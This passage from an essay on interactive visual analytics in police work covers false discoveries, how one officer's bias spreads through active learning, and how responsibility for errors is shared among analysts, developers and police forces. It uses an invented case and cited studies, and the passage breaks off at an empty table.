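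Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people mistake chance patterns for real ones when they explore data visually. They used synthetic data so that they knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights that participants reported were false.

Lecture slides on the experiment by Garg and Wang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, describe a data set about sleep with 10 attributes, including hours slept and stress level, and another about shopping with 12. The researchers built real relationships into each data set, half as many as it had attributes, and made everything else random. Participants explored the data with an interactive charting tool and wrote down what they found, for example that people over 55 sleep less on average than younger people. They reported between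 five and six insights each. The researchers worked out from recordings and eye-tracking that each participant had also made about 22 unreported comparisons. Among these fairly inexperienced participants, familiarity with statistics did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

The 60% figure should not be applied to other settings. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and only five of those pairs had a built-in relationship, so someone naming pairs at random would have been wrong about 89% of the time. The participants did better than that, and they would presumably have reported a smaller share of false patterns if there had been more real ones to find. On a seized phone, though, real connections may be at least as rare as in this experiment.

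Incentives could also matter, since a participant loses little by writing down a doubtful insight. *Odds and insights* describes a crowd-sourced study that rewarded cautious decisions and tested several ways of showing uncertainty in charts. Some of the charts led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction, but participants still did worse than a standard statistical correction.

Confirmation worked much better. Zgraggen and colleagues turned the reported insights into formal hypotheses and tested them in three ways. According to Garg and Wang:

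- When the researchers tested the insights on the same data that had suggested them, 11% of those that passed were false.
- On newly generated data, 4.6% were false.
- On the same data, but with a correction for all the comparisons that participants had made, including the unreported ones, 6% were false.

The third method uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of accepted findings that are false. It ranks the findings from strongest to weakest by their p-values. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a pattern at least as strong. The correction then accepts every finding down to the last one whose p-value is no higher than

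(rank ÷ number of comparisons) × 5%

With 28 comparisons, a single strong finding needs a p-value of about 0.18% or less. If the analyst counted only the five or six comparisons she reported, the limit would be about 0.9%, and random patterns would be more likely to pass as findings. The method therefore depends on a complete list of what she looked at, but few police forces will use eye-trackers to record this.

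Fresh data is simpler, but Martin cannot generate a second phone. He could set half the messages aside before he starts, but the one message that names Carlos might be in the half he doesn't explore. Checking against an independent source is a better option. In the story, he takes a surname and an address from the chats and looks them up in the national register, which is a fair test because he didn't use the register to find them. Searching the register for anyone with some link to Chris would have been a poor test, because a few such links will exist by coincidence among millions of entries.

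The multiple comparisons problem matters most for inferences from timing, frequency and position in a network, which are the things visual analytics displays best. It matters less for much of what an investigator finds, because those findings are not statistical. For example, a message offering a forged certificate for sale is evidence no matter how many other messages the investigator read first.

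### How one officer's prejudice reaches other cases

Fischer and colleagues claim that visual analytics has a fairness advantage, but they concede that it can also make a model less fair. Through active learning, a prejudiced analyst can introduce bias that a fair-minded one would remove.

Suppose an officer is quicker to suspect coded language in a chat written partly in Turkish than in a similar chat in German, though he may be unaware of it. When the system prompts him to label some messages, he marks more of the Turkish ones as relevant. The model has no access to his reasons, only to the features that the relevant messages share. One of these is the language, so the model raises the scores of other messages in Turkish. He labelled perhaps 50 messages, but the model now scores all 40,000 differently. HyperMatrix's preview would show him the change, and he would see it as an improvement.

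If the force keeps the retrained model, a colleague may use it in another investigation. She doesn't share his prejudice, but the model puts Turkish chats at the top of her list, so she reads those first. She finds some offences there, as she would in any large set of chats, and labels them correctly. Her correct labels then reinforce the link that the model learned from his prejudice. Active learning may not expose the mistake either. If the system requests labels only where its predictions are uncertain, it won't request them for chats that it confidently misclassifies because of this link.

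Fischer and colleagues observe that one investigator's discrimination might not affect the police force as a whole, but can become structural once automation multiplies it. They therefore want police to complete in-depth anti-discrimination training before using active learning. The training should come first because an officer's labels take effect as soon as he gives them, and he cannot hold back a prejudice he does not recognise. They think developers like Molly may need the same training, since a mistaken assumption in the design affects every user.

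The paper cites research on prejudice among police officers as evidence of the risk. It does not show that training changes how officers label messages, or measure how far one officer's labels affect another's cases. A force could test the effect of training fairly cheaply by having trained and untrained officers label the same messages in two versions that differ only in the names or the language.

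Besides training, Fischer and colleagues call for regular reviews of how use is changing the system, and suggest comparing officers who labelled the same item differently. A force could also discard the retrained model when a case closes. This would stop prejudice from spreading between cases, but it would also lose useful lessons, such as what "stamps" means. Keeping the model but requiring someone to test it before others use it seems a reasonable compromise, though a busy force may not want to take the time.

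### Showing analysts their own habits

Software might point out biases that analysts don't recognise in themselves. In 2017, Emily Wall and colleagues proposed detecting signs of cognitive bias from the log of an analyst's interactions. Such a measure could, for example, compare the chats she has opened with all the chats on the phone. If 30% of the chats are partly in Turkish but 80% of those she opened are, the system could alert her.

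*Toward a Bias-Aware Future for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Coscia, Chau and Endert, 2020) reports that Wall's group later built such measures into a visual analytics system and used them to capture anchoring. This was a formative study, an early test of whether the measures detect anything useful. It does not show that analysts who see the measures make fewer mistakes.

The main difficulty is that lopsided attention is often correct. Once Martin suspects Carlos, he ought to read Carlos's chats and ignore the ones about football. A log of where he looked doesn't record whether he had a good reason. Coscia and colleagues raise the related question of what a system should do when reducing bias and improving accuracy call for different advice, but they leave it open.

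A gentler approach is to show analysts their history and let them draw their own conclusions. Lumos shows the parts of the data an analyst has examined alongside the whole dataset, so she can see what she has ignored. An earlier technique, HindSight, marks in the chart the items she has visited. Coscia and colleagues report that HindSight changed what users did, though its developers tested it on fairly simple charts. Wider exploration should help an analyst find Carlos's chat, but it also adds comparisons, which increases the risk of false patterns unless she confirms what she finds.

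Fischer and colleagues suggest that the system could prompt analysts to reflect, either by displaying a warning after a search that seems racist or sexist or by blocking the search and explaining why. They did not test this. Blocking looks risky in police work, because an officer investigating a hate crime may need to search for racist words. A warning would delay him by only a few seconds, but he might start dismissing warnings without thinking about them. The differences between prompts in the experiment on AI plans were modest, which is a reason not to expect too much from prompting analysts to reflect.

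### Asking a machine for counterevidence

Another option is to use a language model to test the analyst's hypothesis. *ManiScope* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for judging whether traders are manipulating the price of a cryptocurrency, following Sacha's model of the interactive loop. A language model, GPT-5.5 in this version, receives the analyst's clicks, notes and screenshots, infers the hypothesis she is forming, and looks for gaps in the evidence. It then runs further analyses and returns findings that support, refine or contradict the hypothesis.

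In one case study, an experienced trader noticed a group of connected accounts making suspicious trades around the time a price recovered. The system inferred his hypothesis that the trades had moved the price. It checked a longer period and found that the trades overlapped only with a recovery that lasted less than an hour. It also tried other values for a threshold he had set, which showed that his estimate of the group's share of the currency depended on that choice. He then drew a more cautious conclusion. An investigator who had just decided that someone was guilty could use the same kind of check.

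The user study is less informative. Twelve practitioners each analysed one currency with ManiScope and another with a simpler assistant that only did what they asked. On a seven-point scale, they rated ManiScope higher for organising evidence (6.33 against 4.50), for finding extra evidence (6.17 against 5.08) and for making them confident that the evidence supported their conclusions (6.00 against 4.83). Wen and colleagues did not score the conclusions, because the task has no agreed right answer. The study therefore cannot show whether the greater confidence came with better conclusions.

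It is also unclear how much the system challenged people. It produced 293 findings for 26 hypotheses, and Wen and colleagues sort these by origin and type, not by whether they supported or contradicted the analyst. In the second case study, the language model proposed a new hypothesis about one account and then searched for findings that supported it, which is the kind of one-sided search that counterevidence is supposed to correct. Several participants wanted more criticism from the model, and one asked for it to be "more critical rather than only supportive".

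An assistant that keeps running analyses also adds comparisons. ManiScope's language model generated 112 of the 293 findings itself, about four for every hypothesis, and some findings produced this way will be noise. Software can log every comparison it runs, whereas counting the comparisons an analyst makes by eye requires an eye-tracker. A developer could therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the statistical findings before the analyst sees any of them.

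## Who is responsible for a joint result

Even the most careful analyst will miss some errors. Suppose Martin's report wrongly names a man as a member of The Medics, and police search the man's home. When the man asks who is responsible, he could be asking any of five questions.

### Five senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", adapting a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A fifth sense, the duty to explain, comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his definition to machine learning.

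- Causing the outcome: a person is causally responsible if something she did was a cause of the outcome, even if it was a minor one. The test that Porter and colleagues suggest is whether her act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- Holding a role with duties: Martin has a duty to check his findings, Molly to test her software, and the police leadership to train officers. People have these duties before anything goes wrong.
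- Deserving blame: a person deserves blame for a harm if she helped to cause it through some fault of her own.
- Owing an explanation: this is accountability, the duty to explain and justify a result to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Martin owes it to Judge Muller.
- Being liable in law: a court can make a liable person or organisation pay compensation, obey an order or accept a punishment.

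These responsibilities can fall on different people. Alf and Bert may have helped cause the error, since the model learned from their texts, but they did nothing wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can also be responsible for something she did not cause. Employers often have this vicarious responsibility for what their staff do. Dr. D may have to explain a mistake to a court even if nobody in the police leadership could have prevented it.

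*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns civilian deaths and injuries caused by military teams of people and AI, lists trustworthiness among the senses of "responsibility", as in "a responsible firm". That sense describes a person's or firm's character, so it does not help settle who is responsible for a particular result.

People often reduce responsibility to liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A police force that has won a lawsuit might then conclude that it owes nothing to the man who sued, when it may still owe him an explanation.

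### Knowledge and control

Blame usually requires knowledge and control. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. But ignorance is not always an excuse. Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even if she could not have predicted which subordinate would make a mistake.

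Martin knows the case better than anyone, but he cannot see why the model gives a message a particular score. He controls his threshold, his labels and his report. He has less control over how he works, because Dr. D asked him to try the software and his superiors set his deadlines. An officer who has 12 seconds for each message deserves little blame for approving a bad one, though he may deserve some if he could have complained about the pace and did not.

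Molly knows how she built the model and how it performed in tests, but she has never seen Chris's phone and cannot foresee how Martin will retrain the model. She controls the default settings, what the display shows and when updates go out, although some components come from other firms.

The police force decides whether to buy the software, how much training officers get and whether they may reject the machine's output. It could also measure the error rate on its own closed cases, which Molly probably can't access and Martin has no time to review. But knowledge within the force is scattered, and the IT department may read a notice that never reaches Martin. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can be morally responsible, but treat that responsibility as ultimately belonging to the people in them. If the force should have known about a problem, someone in it should have had the job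 of finding out.

Each party therefore meets the conditions for blame for some choices but not others, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is to blame for the whole result.

### The argument from inseparability

Fischer and colleagues draw a bleaker conclusion. Their argument has three steps:

1. The result emerges from the analyst and the system shaping each other.
2. Nobody can separate what the analyst contributed from what the system contributed.
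3. It is therefore "nearly impossible to clearly define and delineate who is responsible" for a flawed result.

Fischer and colleagues borrow the term "intra-action" from Karen Barad, a philosopher trained in physics, to describe this mutual shaping. In an ordinary interaction, two things that already exist separately affect each other, as when billiard balls collide. In an intra-action, the things become distinct only through their relation to each other. Fischer and colleagues use the term for processes that create something new that cannot be reduced to its parts, such as active learning. After enough rounds of labelling, the model and Martin's judgment each reflect the other.

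This describes well what can happen in the interactive loop, but responsibility also depends on the duties people have outside it. Martin had duties as a police officer before he opened the program, and Molly had duties as its developer. They still have those duties after the software has influenced what Martin believes.

The contributions to a joint finding can be examined individually, but they cannot be divided into shares. Nobody can say that a finding is 70% Martin's and 30% the machine's, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width, even though the width can be measured. With a complete record, an investigator could list every label Martin gave, remove one, run the model again and see whether Carlos still comes out near the top. Fischer and colleagues themselves want systems to record the analyst's actions, the software versions, the training data and the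 starting values of any random processes. Such a record would be of little use if the contributions were inseparable in every sense.

In such a rerun, however, the investigator can recompute only the model's response. If Martin had not given that label, he would have seen a different display and might have done something else next, so the investigator has to guess at his response.

People can be responsible for a joint result even if nobody can separate their contributions. Suppose two officers write a false statement together, rewriting each other's sentences until neither remembers who wrote what. Both are responsible for the statement. To hold them responsible, a court has to ask whether each knew it was false and could have refused to take part, but it doesn't have to work out who wrote each sentence.

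The comparison is imperfect because the two officers had a shared plan, whereas Martin and Molly may never have met. Neither should have to answer for everything the other did, but each can answer for their own choices, which are usually easier to identify than each person's share of the result.

Fischer and colleagues make their claim while discussing reproducibility, and they also say that better records would provide the missing accountability. Their claim is most convincing as a claim about evidence, because without a record of what Martin and the software did, it may well be nearly impossible to find out who was at fault.

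### An update and a threshold

An invented example shows how people can share responsibility for an outcome whose causes nobody can separate. Jonas collects stamps and once sent Chris a message offering to sell him some for €200. The software gives this message a score of 0.4, below the flagging threshold of 0.8. AI-Tech Corp then trains its model on cases in which criminals used "stamps" as a code word, which raises the score to 0.6. Martin, who worries that the software is missing coded messages, lowers the threshold to 0.5. The software now flags Jonas's message. Martin reads it, takes it for an offer of forged certificates and names Jonas in his report. Police search Jonas's flat and find his stamp collection.

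| | Threshold stays at 0.8 | Martin lowers it to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No update (score 0.4) | No flag | No flag |
| Update (score 0.6) | No flag | Flag |

The software flags the message only if both the update and the new threshold are in place, so both changes are causes. Whichever change comes second triggers the flag, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each a share of one half. But the shares would be the same whether Martin chose his threshold carefully or at random, so they don't measure blame.

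Blame depends on what each party could have known and done. In the first scenario, AI-Tech Corp announced the update, warned that messages about stamps would score higher, and advised users to recheck their thresholds.

Molly could have tested the new model on messages from real stamp collectors. She knew that officers could move the threshold, so she should have tested several settings, even though she did not know that Martin would choose 0.5. If she did this and the update found many more real offences with a few extra false alarms, releasing it with a warning was reasonable.

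Martin read the warning, or should have. He could have looked through a sample of the messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 before relying on the new threshold. His more serious fault came later, when he himself decided that Jonas was a suspect. A flag only means that a message may be worth reading, and he could have checked whether Jonas really collected stamps before naming him.

The police force could have kept the same version of the software until the investigation ended, or made someone responsible for rechecking thresholds after every update. If the force received the warning but didn't pass it on, whoever should have passed it on deserves some of the blame, and Martin deserves less.

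Now assume AI-Tech Corp made the update without telling anyone. The week before, Martin had tried a threshold of 0.5 on chats he had already read and found hardly any false alarms. The update made his test out of date, and he had no way of knowing, so he is no longer to blame for the flag. Most of the blame moves to the firm, which knew about the change and could easily have announced it. The force may share the blame if it agreed to a contract that allowed unannounced updates during an investigation.

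Martin's blame for naming Jonas shrinks much less. He may have given some weight to the score, but even without an update notice he could have realised that a man offering stamps might be selling them.

Whether the firm announced the update changes how blame should be assigned, even though the table stays the same. Blame for a joint result therefore depends on more than each party's share in causing it.

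It is also possible that nobody deserves blame. Suppose the firm announced and tested the update, the force rechecked its thresholds, and Martin found no sign that Jonas was a collector. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart describes this kind of harm, where several factors combine in a way nobody anticipated. Jonas would still have a claim to an explanation, and perhaps to compensation.

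### Many hands

Governments had trouble assigning responsibility long before they used machine learning. Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual answers of holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. He argued instead for judging each official by what she caused and whether she acted voluntarily.

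In his later work, he explains what is wrong with the usual answers. When a leader "takes responsibility", she often suffers few consequences, and people may stop looking for anyone else who was responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Thompson advises describing the failure more specifically. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" of a huge oil spill, but it may be possible to find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, although it is hard to say who caused the search of Jonas's flat, we can easily ask who decided not to announce the update.

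Thompson accepts that a disaster can be worse than all the individual faults put together, and that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it. For such cases, he proposes giving particular people the job of watching for defects in how the organisation works and correcting them, or recommending corrections. If they neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame next time. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. In a police force, one of these people could be the officer who rechecks thresholds after every update.

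Thompson also thinks investigators should identify individual mistakes even when they do not want to punish anyone. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, chose not to assign individual blame. As a result, he argues, readers of its report could not tell who had failed to share information or which jobs needed to change.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. She revisited them in 2022 as one of Cooper's co-authors:

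- Many hands: a machine learning system involves people who choose the data, design the model, train it and monitor it. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, so the number of hands keeps growing.
- Bugs: developers can present errors as an unavoidable part of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every useful model makes some mistakes. If a firm promises that its tumour detector is right 94% of the time, it can call each missed tumour an expected error.
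- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for anyone else. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability: software firms claim strong property rights over their products while denying liability for the harm they do. Some also refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, on the grounds that they contain trade secrets.

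Molly's firm could use the second excuse for Jonas by pointing out that the software was still within its promised error rate. But somebody decided that this error rate was acceptable, and somebody decided not to announce the update. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that error rates in general result from human decisions.

They also reject the idea that the source of a harm is impossible to find when many people contributed to it, and call tracing the harms caused by reused models "an addressable technical challenge". This is a reasoned opinion, because they do not trace a real case from start to finish, but the threshold example supports it. An investigator with records of the update and Martin's settings could find out fairly quickly why the software flagged Jonas.

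### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a result, there are too many who might be to blame. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

His argument starts from ordinary machines. An operator can control a machine because its manual describes how it will behave. By using it as the manual describes, she accepts responsibility for that behavior. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

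A machine that keeps learning no longer fits this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will learn. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also cannot prevent all such failures, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that holding someone responsible would be unjust if nobody had enough control. He also thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, which leaves a responsibility gap.

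Visual analytics narrows this gap because the person who retrains the model is also a user who can preview the change and reject it. Much of the control that Molly gives up passes to Martin, but some may pass to nobody. Because of the ripple effect, Martin cannot check every score that his corrections change. If one of these changes misleads a colleague a year later, Molly could not have predicted it and Martin could not reasonably have found it. Nobody may be to blame for that error, unless the force was careless in keeping a retrained model without testing it.

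The flag on Jonas's message is not an example of such a gap, because the model did not change unpredictably. AI-Tech Corp changed it on purpose and could have disclosed the change.

### Tracking and tracing

Designers could try to prevent a responsibility gap rather than accept one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how much control people need over autonomous weapons and other machines to remain responsible for them. They argue that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough, since her task may be just to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

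The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts, even when circumstances change. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use, even if that person was not in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

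AI-Tech Corp's updated model has the same defect as the wolf program if it responds to the word "stamps" rather than to signs of forgery. Martin wanted to find coded offers without accusing collectors, but the system served only the first aim. With active learning, he can improve it by labeling messages from real collectors as irrelevant.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracing with a pilot whose plane steers itself away from collisions. Before take-off, the pilot should check that the plane will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for an accident even though he could no longer prevent it once in the air. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if the accident was not his fault. Similarly, Martin should find out which version of the software he is using, but if the program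 does not show this, responsibility traces back to the people who made or bought it.

These conditions are more useful for designing a system than for deciding who is to blame after it fails. The tracing condition requires at least one responsible person but gives no way to compare the responsibility of several people. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Martin wants leads, while the lawmakers who regulate his work also want to protect people like Jonas, and a threshold that suits one aim may not suit the other.

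### Do deployers accept the risk?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They hold that anyone who puts an unpredictable machine to work knows it is unpredictable and so accepts responsibility for what it does. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports this view. If someone decides an important matter by tossing a coin, others will hold her accountable for the outcome, and she cannot blame the coin. Matthias himself concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

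By this reasoning, the police force is responsible for what happened to Jonas, because it knew that a classifier would sometimes flag innocent people and chose to use one for its benefits.

This is a strong argument that the force owes Jonas an explanation, and probably compensation, because the force took the benefits and Jonas never agreed to the risk. It is a weaker argument for blaming the force. People do not normally blame a hospital when a patient suffers a known complication of a well-performed operation that was worth the risk. If the force tested the software, trained its officers and made fewer mistakes than it would have without the software, accepting the remaining risk may have been the right decision.

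The force can also accept only the risks it could reasonably have known about. After an unannounced update, officers are using a different model from the one whose risks the force accepted. The argument hardly applies to Martin, who did not choose the software.

### Can the system itself be responsible?

According to Porter and colleagues, most philosophers and legal scholars reject holding an AI system responsible for the score it produced, even if no person is fairly to blame, and no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. Philosophers have argued that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness or understanding, or that they cannot act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues give a different reason, that AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do".

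That reason is open to dispute. A software agent built on a language model can refuse a request. Its refusal has causes, but so do human choices, and many philosophers think people can be responsible anyway, provided they can recognise good reasons and act on them. Software agents seem to do this to some extent, so the reason may become less convincing as they improve.

Other objections to holding the software responsible are practical and do not depend on what goes on inside it. The software has no money to compensate Jonas, and it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. More importantly, blaming it would turn attention away from the people who can prevent the next mistake. Cooper and colleagues criticise even the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it places responsibility on the technology instead of the people who develop, own and operate it.

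One might instead hold Martin and the software responsible as a single unit, just as a company can be responsible although it is made up of parts. Fischer and colleagues describe them as "a hybrid of human and machine" and call for ethical frameworks that address the hybrid as well as its parts. Porter and colleagues mention that people might in future recognise human–AI teams as a kind of actor.

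But a company has money, records, and directors who can answer for it. Martin and HyperMatrix have none of these as a pair, and the pair stops existing when he logs off. Since Martin is its only human member, holding the pair responsible would in practice mean blaming him and leaving out Molly and the police force. The idea of a hybrid is more useful for testing, because a force needs to know how many mistakes an officer and the software make together.

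### Responsibility when nobody examines the case

Suppose the force removes Martin from the process. It fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every investigation, and the software automatically requests a search whenever a message scores higher. The update raises the score of Jonas's message to 0.6, and police arrive at his flat without any officer having read the message.

There are now fewer choices to examine. AI-Tech Corp changed the model, and the force chose the threshold and decided that nobody would check the results. Both are still answerable for those choices, and neither can blame a mistake by Martin. The ministers and senior officials behind Robodebt were in the same position.

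Full automation doesn't remove the problem of many hands, since several people at the firm and in the force will have contributed to these decisions. It can also widen the responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so no expert can catch a wrong diagnosis, which can do great harm.

Individual decisions are also harder to explain when they are fully automated. Judge Muller can ask Martin why he thought Jonas was offering forged certificates, which other explanations he considered and whether he checked them. If the software had acted alone, a witness from the firm could describe how the model works and perhaps which words raised the score, but could not explain why anyone believed Jonas was a criminal, because nobody had formed that belief.

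Fischer and colleagues are therefore right that visual analytics makes blame harder to assign, since a court has to examine Martin's choices as well as those of the firm and the force. But it also means that Martin can explain the accusation to the court, provided he had the time and information to reach his own judgment. If he did not, his involvement mainly lets the firm and the force shift blame onto him.

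## The added burdens on analysts and developers

Martin can explain his findings to a judge only if he has put work into reaching them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose he needs 20 seconds to read a message. Reading all 40,000 messages on the phone by hand would take him 222 hours. If the software copied its 300 highest-scoring messages straight into the case file, he would spend no time selecting them. With interactive analysis, he might spend a little over five hours: an hour and 40 minutes reading those 300 messages, just over an hour labelling another 200, and two and a half hours checking what had changed, at 15 minutes after each of ten rounds of labelling.

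He saves almost all the time that manual reading would take, but still spends five hours that full automation would not require. About two-thirds of those hours go on teaching and checking the model, which nobody has to do when reading by hand.

### Four roles for the analyst

Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Visual Analytics* that an analyst working with a learning machine takes on one of four roles, depending on the task, and that her duties change with the role.

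- The explorer doesn't yet know what she is looking for. She used to inspect documents and write queries herself. Now the machine recommends data, labels or charts, so she has to tell it what kind of information she wants and judge its reasons for each recommendation.
- The investigator has a specific question. She used to direct the machine through a series of instructions. Now it also guesses what interests her and fetches evidence she did not request, which she has to evaluate.
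- The teacher corrects the machine so that it learns. Analysts have always had to check a tool's accuracy, but the teacher also has to supply feedback and watch how the output changes in response.
- The judge decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. She used to do this alone. A well-developed model can now point out possible bias, conflicting information or lines of inquiry she has overlooked.

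Martin is an explorer when he opens the phone without knowing who leads The Medics, an investigator when he searches for stamp sales, and a judge when he decides whether to name Carlos. If he could retrain the software, he would also be a teacher when he marked messages as relevant.

A detective working from printed messages also explores, investigates and judges, but does not have to teach a model. Under full automation, Martin would do none of these four jobs, although someone at the firm would still have taught the model.

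### What teaching the machine costs

Giving useful feedback takes more thought than clicking "relevant". If Martin marks Carlos's message, the model might learn to look for the word "stamps", for prices, or for Carlos's writing style. Labels on messages from real collectors would help, but Martin has to find those messages first. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that an analyst may need time to work out how to select and format her feedback so the model learns what she intends.

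After labeling messages, the analyst has to check how the model changed. Suppose one round of labels causes 40 new messages to rise above the threshold and 12 to drop below it. The analyst would naturally read the 40, but one of the 12 might be a message they were relying on or had not yet opened. The results may also be hard to predict, because a machine can form patterns in ways that people find alien.

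Teaching a model can also take time away from developing expertise. Wenskovitch and colleagues give the example of an analyst who corrects an image classifier that confuses vehicles with trees, and learns little from it. Martin would learn nothing from marking messages about football as irrelevant, though he might learn something from deciding whether "package" is a code word. Active learning could help, because the doubtful messages it selects are more likely to make him think. He may also lose skill by leaving the reading to the machine.

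Wenskovitch and colleagues did not measure how large these burdens are. An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that automated help makes work feel easier, even when it requires no teaching. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a program that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the program responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, but they reported just as much difficulty and effort.

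### Blame for the nearest person

Shared analysis also exposes analysts to blame for faults that are not theirs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for the system's failure despite having limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

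Her best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

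Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators. Martin would be in a similar position to the operators if he overlooked a suspect because Molly's display hid weak connections by default.

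Elish uses accidents and press coverage to show that operators can take too much of the blame, but her cases don't show how often they do. Experiments can test whether people tend to blame operators too much.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), 250 participants blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Participants referred to the car's manual, apparently accepting the manufacturer's terms of use. A line in a police software manual requiring officers to verify all results might similarly lead people to blame officers for the software's errors, whether or not the officers had time to do so. Of the 250 participants, 201 rarely or never drove such cars, so opinions may change as more people gain experience with them.

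*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) comes closer to comparing shared analysis with full automation. Participants held a supervisor more responsible for wrongdoing by a supervised AI system than for wrongdoing by a fully autonomous one. When the system had a supervisor, they held all the other people and organisations connected with it less responsible. This shift of blame onto the supervisor may be partly fair, since a supervisor usually has some control. Participants still held everyone involved responsible to a similar degree.

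Machines may also get more credit than blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants judged outcomes produced by a human driver with an AI assistant. When the assistant was active, they held it much more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, but the driver about equally responsible for both. If police react similarly, they will credit the software with finding Carlos but blame Martin for the search of Jonas's flat.

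### Radiologists who disagree with a machine

Studies of doctors show how people judge professionals who depart from a machine's advice. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered imaginary malpractice cases. They blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said this could be "worse for them than if they fail to find something with no AI".

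A tool intended to help can therefore increase its user's exposure to liability. This isn't quite a moral crumple zone, because a radiologist who receives a correct warning has a real chance to act on it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist's reading, or when the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

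The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. The jurors were more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. According to AJMC (2026), the study cannot predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the problem too. The protection also requires a second reading, which Martin could do only for a few important chats.

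Another series of experiments varied both the machine's advice and the doctor's response. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians. In Germany, court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases.

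Participants read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

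| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, following the AI | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
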